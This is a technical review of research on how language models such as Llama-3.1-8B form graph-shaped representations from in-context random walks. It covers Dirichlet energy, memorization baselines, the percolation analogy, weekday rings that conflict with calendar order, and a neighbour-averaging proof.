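A random pattern would score about 0.2 on the sixteen-word grid and 0.15 on the thirty-word lattice, so all three graphs match far better than chance. But the lattice match is much looser than its cosine of 0.75 may suggest. The square of the cosine is the share of one pattern that lies along the other, which is about 90% for the grid and only 56% for the lattice.

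Two features of the comparison affect how far these numbers can be trusted. First, the values for the grid and the lattice come from the last layer, but the ring's come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues used because the ring was visible there. The ring's score therefore describes a layer with a good layout, not a typical layer. Second, z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ have the same eigenvalue on a ring or a square grid, so any rotation of the pair is an equally good spectral embedding. Yang and colleagues make this point to justify rotating their predicted grid to line it up with Llama's. Comparing the two planes, instead of taking cosines between individual axes, would keep this arbitrary rotation from affecting the result.

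Park and colleagues also checked whether the energy falls just because all the words' vectors draw together, which would bring it close to zero without producing any layout. They recalculated the energy after centring the representations and dividing them by their standard deviation. This standardization gives identical vectors infinite energy instead of zero, because their standard deviation is zero. The curves kept their general shape but became noisier, especially for the rings, as expected when dividing by a small and variable number. The distinct points in the plots and the model's high accuracy are also evidence against the vectors collapsing together. Llama's layout therefore reflects a change in which words are close together, not just a general contraction.

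### Whether the model minimizes energy

Under the theorem, minimizing the energy subject to suitable lower bounds produces a spectral embedding in the PCA plot. The converse is not proven, so a spectral embedding in the plot does not show that the energy is at its minimum.

The four-word ring provides a counterexample. Suppose the words stay at the corners of the square, but in a third dimension apple and clock move up by 0.7 while sand and bird move down by 0.7. The words still vary slightly more along each of the square's two axes than along the new dimension, so a PCA plot shows a perfect square. But every edge is now longer, which raises the energy from 8 to 15.84 and the normalized energy from 0.5 to 0.66, almost exactly the chance level. This is a reason to report the energy alongside the plots, as Park and colleagues did. It also means that cosines of 0.95 for the first two components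 do not determine how far the other thirteen are from the minimum.

A low-energy layout can also arise without any search for one. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) gave each word a random vector, added the average of its neighbours' vectors once, and obtained a clear grid. Yang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original paper, argued in July 2025 that falling energy is an effect of a process like this, not its cause.

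The measured energy never reaches zero. Park and colleagues reasonably cite this as further evidence that the representations have not collapsed, but it also shows that the model does not minimize the energy without constraints. The floors can account for the remaining energy, since the lowest energy they allow is positive. However, nobody knows the floors in advance, so one could choose them afterward to fit almost any final value. A sharper test would take the singular values of the actual representations, calculate the lowest energy that a matrix with those values could have, and compare it with the measured energy.

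### In-context learning as optimization

Park and colleagues present their results as evidence for a broader theory that Johannes von Oswald, Ekin Akyürek and others had developed on much simpler problems. In a typical problem, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function, and the model has to give the output for a new input. In this theory, the model's layers gradually improve an estimate of the function through something like gradient descent, the standard method of reducing an error in small steps. The estimate is held in the activations, not the weights. If the same applied to graph tracing, the layers would improve the words' vectors, and the Dirichlet energy would take the place of the error.

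The mathematics makes this more plausible than it may sound. A gradient-descent step on the energy changes each word's vector to

hᵢ + η Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (hⱼ − hᵢ),

where η is a small step size. Each word moves towards its neighbours. An attention head that reads from a word's neighbours and adds what it finds to the word's own vector could do something similar, with no representation of the energy anywhere in the model.

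On the four-word ring with η = 0.1, each step leaves the constant pattern unchanged, multiplies the two patterns that form the square by 0.8, and multiplies the alternating pattern by 0.6. After five steps, 33% of the square and 8% of the alternating pattern remain. Because a PCA plot adjusts to the remaining variation, it would show the square more and more clearly as the energy approached zero. Gradient descent that stops early can therefore produce the layout without any floors, but if it continues, the words collapse to a single point.

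The evidence for the link is still thin. Researchers calculate the energy from the true graph, but the model has only the pairs seen so far, so it could at most reduce the energy on that part of the graph. The hypothesis is also that energy falls as the context grows, whereas the steps in the simpler theory are layers. Minegishi and colleagues did find that energy fell across layers in a related setting. They gave Gemma-2 models two sets of symbols with the same pattern of relations and asked for the counterpart of one symbol in the other set. The energy, calculated on a graph that joined counterparts, dropped in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. They too connected this to gradient descent, but they acknowledge that several of their findings about mechanisms rest mainly on correlations. More direct evidence would be that each layer's update to the vectors points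 in a direction that lowers the energy, more than we would expect from the neighbour-averaging of ordinary attention heads.

The theorem does bear on when a layout should appear. On a graph that is still in disconnected pieces, any pattern that is constant within each piece has zero energy, so the leading components of an energy-minimizing arrangement would show little beyond which piece each word belongs to. If the model works from the edges it has seen, no map should be visible until the walk has joined most of the words together. Park and colleagues used this idea, with an analogy to percolation in physics, to explain why accuracy improves so abruptly.

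## The abrupt improvement as context grows

Park and colleagues tracked rule-following accuracy and Dirichlet energy in Llama-3.1-8B as the context grew from one token to roughly a thousand. On the grid, the ring and the hexagonal lattice, accuracy improved very slowly at first and then much faster when plotted against context length on a logarithmic axis. The energy, measured at layers 18 and 30, reached its minimum shortly before the fast improvement began. The other four models showed the same order on all three graphs.

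Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure of the graph before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganized vectors enable it to predict well. The order of events fits this reading, but it would also fit a single process that changes both the vectors and the predictions and shows up in the energy first. The conclusion further requires that copying from the prompt can't account for the accuracy curve and that the energy minimum marks the moment when the layout forms, and both claims are open to challenge.

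### The transition point

To locate the change, Park and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to each accuracy curve on the logarithmic axis. If the lines meet at context length t*, the fitted accuracy is

a + b₁ log(t/t*) before t*, and a + b₂ log(t/t*) after it,

where a is the accuracy at the joint and the second slope, b₂, is steeper than the first. The transition point is t*. For the sixteen-word grid, Park and colleagues obtained a transition point of 25.58 examples, and for the ten-word ring 12.86. On the grid an example is one step of the walk. On the ring, where the input consists of random pairs, it is presumably one pair.

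They repeated the exercise on grids of 16 to 361 words, rings of 10 to 1,000 words and hexagonal lattices of up to 286 words. The two phases appeared at every size, and the transition point, t*, moved to longer contexts as the graph grew. For grids with m words on each side, t* followed a power law, t* ≈ c·mᵏ. They found a power law for the hexagonal lattices too.

This regularity makes it unlikely that the two phases are specific to one graph. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a larger graph contains more to learn under any explanation. Even a model that only memorized what it had read would follow a power law, since it would need context in proportion to the number of words, m². Different explanations could predict different exponents, so the value of k is more informative than the power-law fit itself.

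### Two memorization baselines

A model could do well at graph tracing by looking up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues call this the memorization solution. Any word that followed the current word earlier is its neighbour in the graph, so a perfect memorizer scores 1 if the current word has occurred before and 0 otherwise.

To turn this into a curve, they assumed that each of the l earlier tokens is an independent draw from the n words, all equally likely. One draw misses the current word with probability (n − 1)/n, and all l draws miss it with that probability raised to the power l. The expected score is therefore

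P(seen at least once) = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

They also considered a memorizer that needs two sightings of a word. Its score is lower by the probability of exactly one sighting:

P(seen at least twice) = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ − (l/n)·((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹.

With 25 words and 50 tokens, (24/25)⁵⁰ is 0.13, so the first formula gives 0.87. The probability of seeing a word exactly once is 2 × (24/25)⁴⁹, or 0.27, so the second formula gives 0.87 − 0.27 = 0.60. The table shows how both baselines grow for 25 words.

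| Tokens so far | Seen at least once | Seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Park and colleagues compared these curves with Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25. Neither curve matched Llama's slow phase followed by a fast one, which they took as a sign that the model "is likely engaging in a more intriguing mechanism" than regurgitation. At the fitted transition point of the sixteen-word grid, the formulas give 0.81 and 0.48, so a perfect one-sighting memorizer would already be most of the way to full accuracy when Llama's fast phase begins.

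### What the baselines leave out

The comparison rules out a model that recalls every word perfectly after seeing it once or twice. Whether it rules out copying in general depends on the assumptions behind the formulas.

Independent draws describe a walk poorly, because a walk often steps back to the word it just left. On the sixteen-word grid, the third word of a walk repeats the first about a third of the time, whereas the first formula gives 12% after two tokens. A walk also lingers in one region and visits corners less often than the centre, so the last few words can take longer to appear than the formula implies. Correcting the early part of the curve would make perfect memorization fit Llama worse, because the corrected baseline would start higher.

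The assumption of perfect recall matters more. Suppose a copying mechanism has only a one-in-four chance of using each sighting of a word. The expected score becomes 1 − (1 − 1/(4n))ˡ, which for 25 words is 0.39 after 50 tokens and 0.87 after 200. This is the one-sighting curve stretched over contexts four times as long. If the mechanism also needs several sightings before it responds, its curve starts flatter and then rises more sharply, as the second column of the table does relative to the first. Real induction heads spread their attention over many positions, and the model weighs their output against everything else it computes, so gradual copying, which the two baselines don't test, is more realistic than perfect recall.

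On hexagonal lattices of 48, 70, 126 and 286 words, Llama's accuracy was generally below both baselines, and Park and colleagues suggested that the model might be using a different process. But a model that copied inefficiently would also fall below a baseline that assumes perfect copying. Accuracy above the one-sighting curve would be harder to explain by copying, because the model would have to predict well at words whose successors it has never seen.

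Edges run both ways, so the word before the current one is always a valid answer in a walk. A model that always named that word would have a rule-following accuracy of 1 from the second token on, for a graph of any size. Llama evidently doesn't do this at the start of a prompt. The prompt already contains enough information to give a valid answer, so the slow phase, at least on the grids, reflects how long Llama takes to use that information.

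### A measured marker for copying

The October 2026 study *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* replaced the formulas with counts from the walks. For one marker, the researchers counted positions where the current word had already appeared with a successor at least once, and for the other, at least twice. The share of such positions shows when copying a known successor becomes possible. It accounts for the backtracking and uneven visits of real walks, but not for imperfect recall. The researchers present the markers as a guide to timing, not an upper limit on what a model could learn about the graph.

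Their accuracy curves average 200 trials on three-by-three and four-by-four grids, with contexts of up to 2,048 words for the two smaller model sizes and 4,096 for the largest. They drew the labels from 64 common nouns and ran one walk from every starting node in each trial. The plots show the models' accuracy and both markers on the same logarithmic axis, so readers can see how far accuracy lags behind the opportunity to copy.

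The study mainly examined how a network's use of context depends on the way it acquires its depth. A depth-grown model starts training with four layers. Its developers repeatedly duplicate a block of four layers until the model reaches full size, and the copies then train independently. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once on each token. In the largest comparison, a conventional model, a grown model and a looped model each applied 36 layers and trained on the same 100 billion tokens, but the looped model had only 28 distinct layers.

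On ordinary text, the grown and looped models both improved more between early and late positions than the conventional model did. The grown model was worse than the conventional model at predicting early tokens, caught up at around position 1,000 and was better after that. The looped model stayed worse, so its larger gain is partly due to its weaker start.

The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from just two of these. Switching off induction heads removed more of the gain from context in the grown and looped models than in the conventional model.

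If copying drives graph tracing, these differences should affect the accuracy curves, for example by making the fast phase start earlier or end higher in models that rely more on induction heads. But the researchers didn't switch off heads during graph tracing, and their conclusions about architecture rest on the other experiments. They also trained only one model of each type at each size, so a modest difference between two curves could come from the training run rather than the architecture. The paper found that grown and looped networks acquire in-context learning in fewer training steps, but this isn't direct evidence of how many prompt tokens a finished model needs.

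### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues explain the transition using the zero-energy patterns of a disconnected graph, which are constant within each connected piece. If the edges seen so far join the sixteen words into three separate pieces, there are three independent zero-energy patterns. One is constant across all the words, and PCA removes it. The other two would take up the first two principal components of an energy-minimizing arrangement, so the plot would show three dots, each with all of one piece's words stacked on top of one another, and no grid. In general, q pieces take up q − 1 components. Each word that has not yet appeared counts as its own piece, so there are many pieces early in a prompt.

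Percolation theory describes how a piece large enough for a readable map could form. In bond percolation, one adds edges at random between unconnected nodes. The connected pieces stay small until the density of edges passes a critical value, and then one of them grows to hold a substantial share of the nodes. In the simplest case, a very large network in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to get an edge, the critical density is an average of one neighbour per node. Below it, the largest piece holds a negligible share. At an average of 1.1 neighbours the share is 18%, at 1.5 it is 58%, and at 2 it is 80%. The share changes continuously at the critical density but its slope jumps, which physicists call a second-order transition. The curve is flat up to that point and then climbs, much like the two fitted lines.

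Park and colleagues wrote that "the analogy is still loose". Percolation theory describes very large graphs, and in small ones the corner is blurred. They estimated that testing a theory of how the transition point scales would require graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of a hundred, but their grids differ by a factor of about 23. Their rings span a factor of a hundred, but they plotted the scaling law only for grids and hexagonal lattices.

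Even in a larger graph, the edges seen in a single walk would always form one connected piece, because each step starts where the last one ended. That piece grows by at most one word per step, so it can't show the sudden growth that occurs in percolation when separate clusters merge. The random pairs on the ring can form separate clusters, but on a long ring no cluster dominates until nearly every edge is present. With one edge in a hundred missing, the pieces are only about a hundred words long on average. The ten-word ring has its fitted transition at about 13 examples. If each example is a pair, the model has by then seen 7.4 of the ten edges on average, and the ring is usually still in two or three pieces.

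A looser version of the hypothesis avoids this objection. The relevant edges might be only those that the model has registered strongly enough to use, rather than every edge in the prompt. Separate clusters of registered edges could then merge even during a walk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes a similar idea for training, in which the nodes are regularities that a network has learned and a capability appears when enough of them connect. For graph tracing, this version would need a way to measure which edges the model has registered without relying on the accuracy curve that the hypothesis is meant to explain.

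### How abrupt is the change?

Park and colleagues describe the change in three ways. In the caption to the main curves, they write that the model develops its representation "continuously", but in the captions for the larger set of graphs they refer to "an abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance. They also compare the change to a second-order transition, which falls between these descriptions because it implies an accuracy curve with a corner but no jump. Their fit of two connected lines supports at most this third description.

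The two-line fit may not even establish that the curve has a corner. Two straight lines fitted to any curve that bends upward will meet somewhere, even if the curve has none. The memorization baselines are smooth, yet on a logarithmic axis the second one also has a slow phase and a fast phase. It gains 0.04 between 5 and 10 tokens and 0.34 between 25 and 50, though the context doubles in both intervals. On an ordinary axis, the one-sighting baseline has no slow phase, and its gain per token is largest at the beginning. A logarithmic axis can't create a true corner, but it can make steady accumulation look like slow growth followed by a sudden rise.

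A better test would compare the two lines with a smooth curve on new data. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan et al., 2026) fitted such a curve to graph tracing. The curve comes from a model of gradual belief updating, and its transition is the point of fastest change, not a corner. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) used a different task, in which prompts contained up to 128 examples of a persona's answers. It also found slow, fast and flat phases, which a model in which evidence accumulates smoothly predicted closely.

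The apparent speed of the fast phase also depends on the choice of axis. If accuracy on the sixteen-word grid followed a straight line on the logarithmic axis from the transition point at 26 tokens to its high level at 1,000, it would complete half of its rise by about token 160 and need another 840 tokens for the other half. On an ordinary axis, the same curve would rise quickly at first and gradually level off.

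Averaging can have the opposite effect and hide sudden jumps. Researchers usually average the accuracy curve over many walks, and the 2026 replication in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* averaged over sixteen. If accuracy jumped at a different time in each walk, the average would rise smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that smooth totals can hide discrete abilities. In the one-sighting baseline, an extreme case, each word's score goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, and only the average over words and prompts rises gradually.

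Comparing accuracy on frequent and rare words could help tell these explanations apart. If the model copies, its accuracy at each word should depend mainly on how often that word has already appeared with a successor. If it infers the whole graph at once, accuracy should rise at about the same time for frequent and rare words. A curve averaged over all words mixes the two effects.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), whose authors include Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka from the graph-tracing team, proposes three conditions for calling a change emergent. Performance on a task should improve suddenly, several tasks should improve at the same time, and the model should learn a precise structure behind the data at that point. The graph-tracing curves are relevant to the first condition, subject to the doubts above. They can't meet the second because they measure only one task.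 Whether the third is met depends on whether the layout forms when accuracy turns upward.

The timing of the layout is hard to reconcile with the energy curves. If the fitted transition point marks the same rise in accuracy that follows the energy minimum, the energy on the sixteen-word grid reaches that minimum within the first few dozen tokens. But the grid in Llama's PCA plots was still becoming clearer between 200 and 1,400 tokens. Kowalyshyn and colleagues likewise found only a partial ring at 200 tokens, near the transition in their experiment, and a clear one at 1,400. A recognizable map appears well after the first few dozen tokens and seems to develop gradually.

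Part of the early fall in energy may come from how Park and colleagues averaged the vectors. With their sixteen prompts and 50-token window, each word has one vector at a context length of 1, about 25 at a length of 25, and about 50 from a length of 50 onward. If individual vectors vary randomly around a word's true average with variance s², the squared distance between two means of k vectors includes an extra 2s²/k. This term shrinks by 96% between the first token and the 25th, even if the model learns nothing about the graph.

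The standardized energy, which removes changes in overall spread, falls much less than the unstandardized energy. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grid, the axis of the main plot runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, so the drop could be as large as four-fifths. The axis of the standardized plot runs from about 0.09 to 0.13, which limits the drop to less than a third. Much of the early decline could therefore come from distances shrinking overall, with a smaller part due to neighbours moving closer together than other words. A fairer comparison of timing would keep the number of vectors per word constant. jackransome's method does this once every word has appeared four times, because it averages the last four occurrences of each word.

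## Days of the week: when pretrained meaning resists

Before the prompt begins, Llama places the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, whereas the unrelated words on the grids have no strong arrangement. Park and colleagues used the days to test what happens when a prompt gives words a conflicting order. They put the seven days on a ring in a new order and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it, as they had done with the ten foods.

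One possible ring runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, and back to Monday. Every step skips a day, so no two neighbours are consecutive days. If the days are placed in calendar order around a circle, the ring's edges form a seven-pointed star. Park and colleagues show a star structure and say that it links non-neighbouring days, although their appendix describes the order as a random shuffle. A shuffle would seldom produce such a ring, because only 23 of the 360 possible rings of seven days avoid every pair of consecutive days.

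### Two kinds of override

At layer 21, the first two principal components of the mean word representations still show the calendar circle, and the new ring appears in the third and fourth. But on the food ring, the new order took over the first two components.

Llama's predictions change more completely. They follow the calendar at the start of the prompt, but accuracy on the calendar order drops very quickly once the pairs contradict it. The remaining accuracy declines slowly while the predictions shift to the new ring. With enough context, Llama performs well on the new ring.

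So Llama's answers follow the graph in the prompt rather than the calendar, but the calendar still dominates the geometry of its vectors. These results are compatible, because later layers can use a small component as well as a large one. They show that Llama can give answers that fit the new graph without first replacing its old map. But they don't show that the answers come from the third and fourth components, since Llama could also copy valid neighbours from earlier pairs.

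Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy on the new ring separately for the first two components and for the third and fourth. It fell only in the third and fourth, which contain the new ring. This matches the plots, but raw energy depends on scale, so the curves would be more informative if shown with the variance of each pair.

### Overriding the meaning of single words

Experiments on redefined words also find that an old meaning can persist after the answers have changed. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave short definitions to 11 versions of open models, such as one defining "doctor" as "forest", and then asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang measured how strongly each model preferred "forest" to "hospital". For comparison, Wang replaced "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" and left everything else the same.

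In one example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's margin for "forest" over "hospital" was 16.6 nats with bland words but only 8.0 with "doctor". A nat is a unit of log probability, and a margin of 8.0 nats still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". The model would therefore give the right answer even though the old association halved the margin. The average reduction was between 1.3 and 2.7 nats in all 11 versions. The margin shrank more for words with a stronger pull towards the old associate, except when the definition replaced a word with its opposite, such as "small" with "big".

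Models usually adopt a new definition given in the prompt, though less often for common words. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) redefined 150 Mandarin nouns, for example by stating that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, to translate sentences containing them into English. The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations overall, in 71% for the most frequent words and in 79% for the least frequent. Day names are common words, so some resistance is expected, but an eight-point gap is too small to explain much of the weekday result.

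The choice of model mattered far more. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-LLM-7B used the new meaning in 25% of translations and Gemma-3-27B in 98%. In all four families that the researchers tested at two sizes, the larger model used the new meaning more often. The calendar may therefore persist much more or less in other models than it does in Llama-3.1-8B.

The weekday prompt gives only examples of use, with no definition. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) compared the effects of definitions and examples on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 870 ordered pairs of words. An instruction to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% where the other word belonged, as at the end of "The cat chased the tiny gray". Without an instruction, a single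 sentence that used "letter" in place of "mouse" had almost no such effect. But after an instruction, one sentence with "mouse" in its ordinary sense was enough to reverse the preference. One example can apparently restore an old meaning much more easily than it can establish a new one, which is consistent with the weekday prompt needing many pairs.

Flipped-label experiments are a closer comparison, because they teach a new meaning through repeated examples. A typical prompt shows film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped. Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that models of GPT-3's size could eventually adopt the swap but smaller ones could not, according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025). Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples per prompt. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct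 gave the true label for over 90% of film reviews. After eight swapped examples, it gave the true label about 48% of the time and the swapped label about 52%.

With two labels, that is close to guessing. The examples had weakened the old meaning without establishing the new one, much as Llama's calendar answers decline before answers based on the new ring replace them. Krishna Kumar concludes from an override rate of zero that models of this size cannot override label meanings. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The loss of accuracy also grew from 5–10 points with one example to more than 40 with eight, so a longer prompt might have completed the switch.

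Model size does not set a strict limit either. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that require understanding the prompt text. Transformers improved the most as the number of examples grew.

### How badly the calendar fits the new ring

Simple geometry gives the energy that a perfect calendar circle would have on the new ring, though Park and colleagues did not calculate it. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, two days separated by an angle θ have a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ. If the new ring joins days that are two apart, its neighbours are 2 × 360/7 = 102.9 degrees apart on the calendar circle, and each edge contributes 2.45. If the days were instead arranged in the order of the new ring, neighbours would be 51.4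 degrees apart and each edge would contribute 0.75.

The ring has seven edges and seven words, so these numbers also equal the energy divided by the sum of the words' squared distances from the centre (the energy per unit of variance). The table includes a ring that joins days three apart.

| Arrangement of the seven days | New ring joins days two apart | New ring joins days three apart |
|---|---|---|
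| Order of the new ring | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random order, on average | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Calendar order | 2.45 | 3.80 |

One trip around the first ring goes twice around the calendar, so the calendar circle is that ring's second harmonic. On the other ring it is the third harmonic, which has the highest energy of any arrangement of seven words. A less regular ring that avoids consecutive days mixes steps of two and three days, so the calendar circle's energy on it lies between 2.45 and 3.80. The calendar circle fits all of these rings worse than a random order would.

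In Llama, the calendar circle remains the larger pattern even though it has more energy per unit of variance. If the new ring joins days two apart and the calendar circle has twice the new ring's variance, the energy is 2 × 2.45 + 0.75 = 5.65. Swapping the two variances would lower it to 2.45 + 2 × 0.75 = 3.95. If Llama does minimize the energy, something must prevent this swap.

The harmonics also raise a doubt about the new ring. If the vectors for the days have roughly the symmetry of the calendar, their differences split into three planes, one for the calendar circle and one each for its second and third harmonics. The second harmonic would probably be the next largest after the calendar circle, because slowly varying patterns tend to be stronger in the word statistics that produce such circles. It would then fill the third and fourth principal components even in ordinary text, and it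 places days three apart next to each other.

A ring that joins days three apart could therefore appear in those components before Llama learned anything from the prompt. A ring that joins days two apart matches the third harmonic, so seeing it there would be better evidence of learning. The fall in energy with context suggests that the prompt did change these components. Plotting the same components for the days in ordinary text would show how much of the ring was already present.

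### What could keep the old circle in place

In July 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed an explanation of how context suppresses a word's original meaning. They proved, for a simplified transformer, that repeated averaging over neighbours weakens high-frequency patterns, which change sharply along the graph's edges, relative to smooth ones. They argued that greater depth and longer context therefore erase the high-frequency parts of a word's original meaning. The calendar circle is a high-frequency pattern on the new ring, so it should be easy to suppress, but it was still the largest pattern at layer 21. Yang and colleagues did not test the weekday case.

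The theorem describes the limit in which both the context and the number of layers grow without bound, but Llama has only 32 layers. A longer context makes each average over neighbours more accurate without adding more rounds of averaging. Each new "Monday" also starts from the same fixed vector, however many pairs come before it. A longer context alone therefore can't remove the calendar circle.

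Depth may also have less effect than the simplified model suggests, because that model has no residual stream. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues argue algebraically that adding one slows the damping but does not prevent it, provided the graph separates smooth and sharp patterns clearly enough. They did not test this experimentally.

A calculation, again not from either paper, shows how much the residual stream could matter. On the ring that joins days two apart, Monday's neighbours are Wednesday and Saturday. On the calendar circle, the average of these two days is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, on the side opposite Monday. In a layout that follows the new ring, their average is 0.62 of the radius from the centre, on Monday's side. A layer that adds a tenth of the neighbours' average to each day's vector therefore multiplies the radius of the calendar circle by 0.978 and that of the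 new ring by 1.062.

After 20 such layers, the new ring's variance has grown by a factor of 28 relative to the calendar circle's. If each layer instead replaced the vector with an equal mix of itself and its neighbours' average, the factor would be about six trillion, and the new ring would end up larger for any plausible initial ratio. With the residual stream, the calendar circle can remain larger if it starts out large enough. The table gives the initial ratio of variances above which it would still be larger after 20 layers.

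| Share of the neighbours' average added by each layer | New ring joins days two apart | New ring joins days three apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 22 |
| 10% | 28 | 490 |

Real layers do much more than add neighbours, so these figures only illustrate that a pattern that starts out largest could stay largest through much of the network. They also suggest why unrelated words behave differently. Weekdays start with one pattern much larger than the rest. The variation among unrelated words is probably spread over many patterns of similar size, so a modest gain would make the smoothest ones the largest.

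Measurements of the calendar circle in Llama-3.1-8B support parts of this explanation. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that combined clock times with days, such as "It was {time} on {day}", and found that the plane of the circle held 25% of the total variance, even though the clock times varied too. In neutral prompts, the days kept their calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28. The circle was also much clearer at the weekday's own position than at later positions, as expected if the circle comes mainly from the word's own vector.

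Ordinary context does not rearrange the circle either. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The day vectors shifted considerably from one excerpt to another, but all seven mostly shifted together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. But the excerpts were short and did not systematically contradict the calendar, so they are a weaker test than a long prompt built on a ring that puts the days in a different order.

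None of these papers tests whether depth, the residual stream or the initial variance accounts for the weekday result. One could test the effect of the initial variance by shrinking the calendar circle in an early layer and checking whether the new ring then replaces it in the first two components. Tracking both patterns from layer to layer would test the role of depth. If the calendar circle remains only because the network is too shallow, the new ring should keep growing relative to it after layer 21.

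## July 2025: a proof that averaging over neighbours produces the layout

The energy hypothesis describes where the words' vectors end up but doesn't explain how they get there. Yang and colleagues proposed that attention heads repeatedly average each word with its neighbours on the graph, which gradually removes every pattern except the smoothest ones. They call this process double convergence. Within a layer, the vectors for different occurrences of a word draw together as the context grows. From one layer to the next, the points they settle on move into the shape of the graph.

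### Four kinds of attention

In a real transformer, the heads decide where to attend on the basis of the vectors, and the vectors depend on what earlier heads have done. This loop makes proofs very difficult. Yang and colleagues cut it by fixing the attention patterns in advance. In their model, the attention in each layer is a mixture of four kinds of connection:

| Connection | Where the current word attends |
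|---|---|
| Self | occurrences of the same word |
| Neighbour | occurrences of words next to it on the graph |
| Any word | all tokens so far |
| First token | the first token of the prompt |

The prompt lists every word once and then follows a random walk. For the self, neighbour and any-word connections, each position has to spread its attention over the eligible words roughly in proportion to how often each has occurred, without concentrating on the beginning of the prompt. After attention, each layer applies the same function to every position separately, and this function represents the rest of the layer.

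### Settling within a layer

The first theorem concerns a single attention step. Suppose that the vectors entering it have nearly settled, so that an occurrence of word i at position k lies within γ/√k of some fixed point zᵢ, where γ is a constant. If word i attends only to words in a set S(i), the outputs also settle, at

zᵢ′ = (Σⱼ πⱼ zⱼ) / (Σⱼ πⱼ), with both sums over the words j in S(i).

Here πⱼ is the fraction of steps that a long walk spends at word j. The distance to the new point again shrinks like 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the first layer, the condition holds automatically because every occurrence of a word starts with the same vector.

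On Park and colleagues' grid, "bird" has the neighbours "apple", "car" and "milk", which have two, three and four neighbours respectively. A long walk visits them in the ratio 2:3:4, so neighbour attention from "bird" settles at a mixture of 2/9 of the vector for "apple", 3/9 of the vector for "car" and 4/9 of the vector for "milk". Early in the prompt the mixture can be quite different, because the walk may have stayed near "apple" and rarely visited "milk".

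Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the context length halves the bound on the error. This is consistent with the gradual sharpening of Llama's grid between 200 and 1,400 tokens. But the bound doesn't explain the transition point, the context length at which accuracy turns upward.

### Smoothing from layer to layer

Combining the four kinds of connection gives the change that one attention step makes to the settled points:

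zᵢ′ = α zᵢ + β Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ zⱼ + ω z̄ + τ v₁.

The weights α, β, ω and τ belong to the self, neighbour, any-word and first-token connections, and they add up to one. Pᵢⱼ is the share of neighbour attention that word i gives to word j, z̄ is the average over all words, weighted by visits, and v₁ is the vector of the first token. The terms ω z̄ and τ v₁ shift every word's point by the same amount. PCA subtracts that shift, so the layout depends only on the self and neighbour terms.

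A ring of ten words shows what these two terms do. Number the positions m = 0 to 9, and describe any pattern on the ring as a sum of waves, or harmonics. Harmonic k goes up and down k times on the way round and gives position m the value cos(2πkm/10), or the matching sine. The average of the two neighbours' values is

½ cos(2πk(m − 1)/10) + ½ cos(2πk(m + 1)/10) = cos(2πk/10) · cos(2πkm/10).

Neighbour averaging therefore multiplies harmonic k by cos(2πk/10) without changing its shape. If half of the attention goes to the word itself and half to its neighbours, a layer multiplies harmonic k by ½ + ½ cos(2πk/10).

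| Harmonic | Neighbour average alone | One layer | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The sine and cosine of the first harmonic, used as coordinates, place the ten words in order around a circle. If the words start with random vectors, this pair accounts for about 22% of the variance between them. After five layers of attention that only averages over neighbours, it accounts for 96%, and a PCA plot would show a clean ring.

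The second theorem extends this to any connected graph. The waves become eigenvectors of a matrix M, which describes neighbour averaging on a graph whose edge between words i and j has weight πᵢπⱼ. Yang and colleagues divide the non-constant eigenvectors into a smooth group and a sharp group, and prove that

(size of the sharp part) / (size of the smooth part) → 0

as first the context and then the number of layers goes to infinity. This requires that attention damp the sharp group more than the smooth one in every layer, and that the rest of the layer not undo the difference. M has the same eigenvectors as a normalized version of the graph's Laplacian, which is why the surviving patterns draw the graph much as its spectral embedding does.

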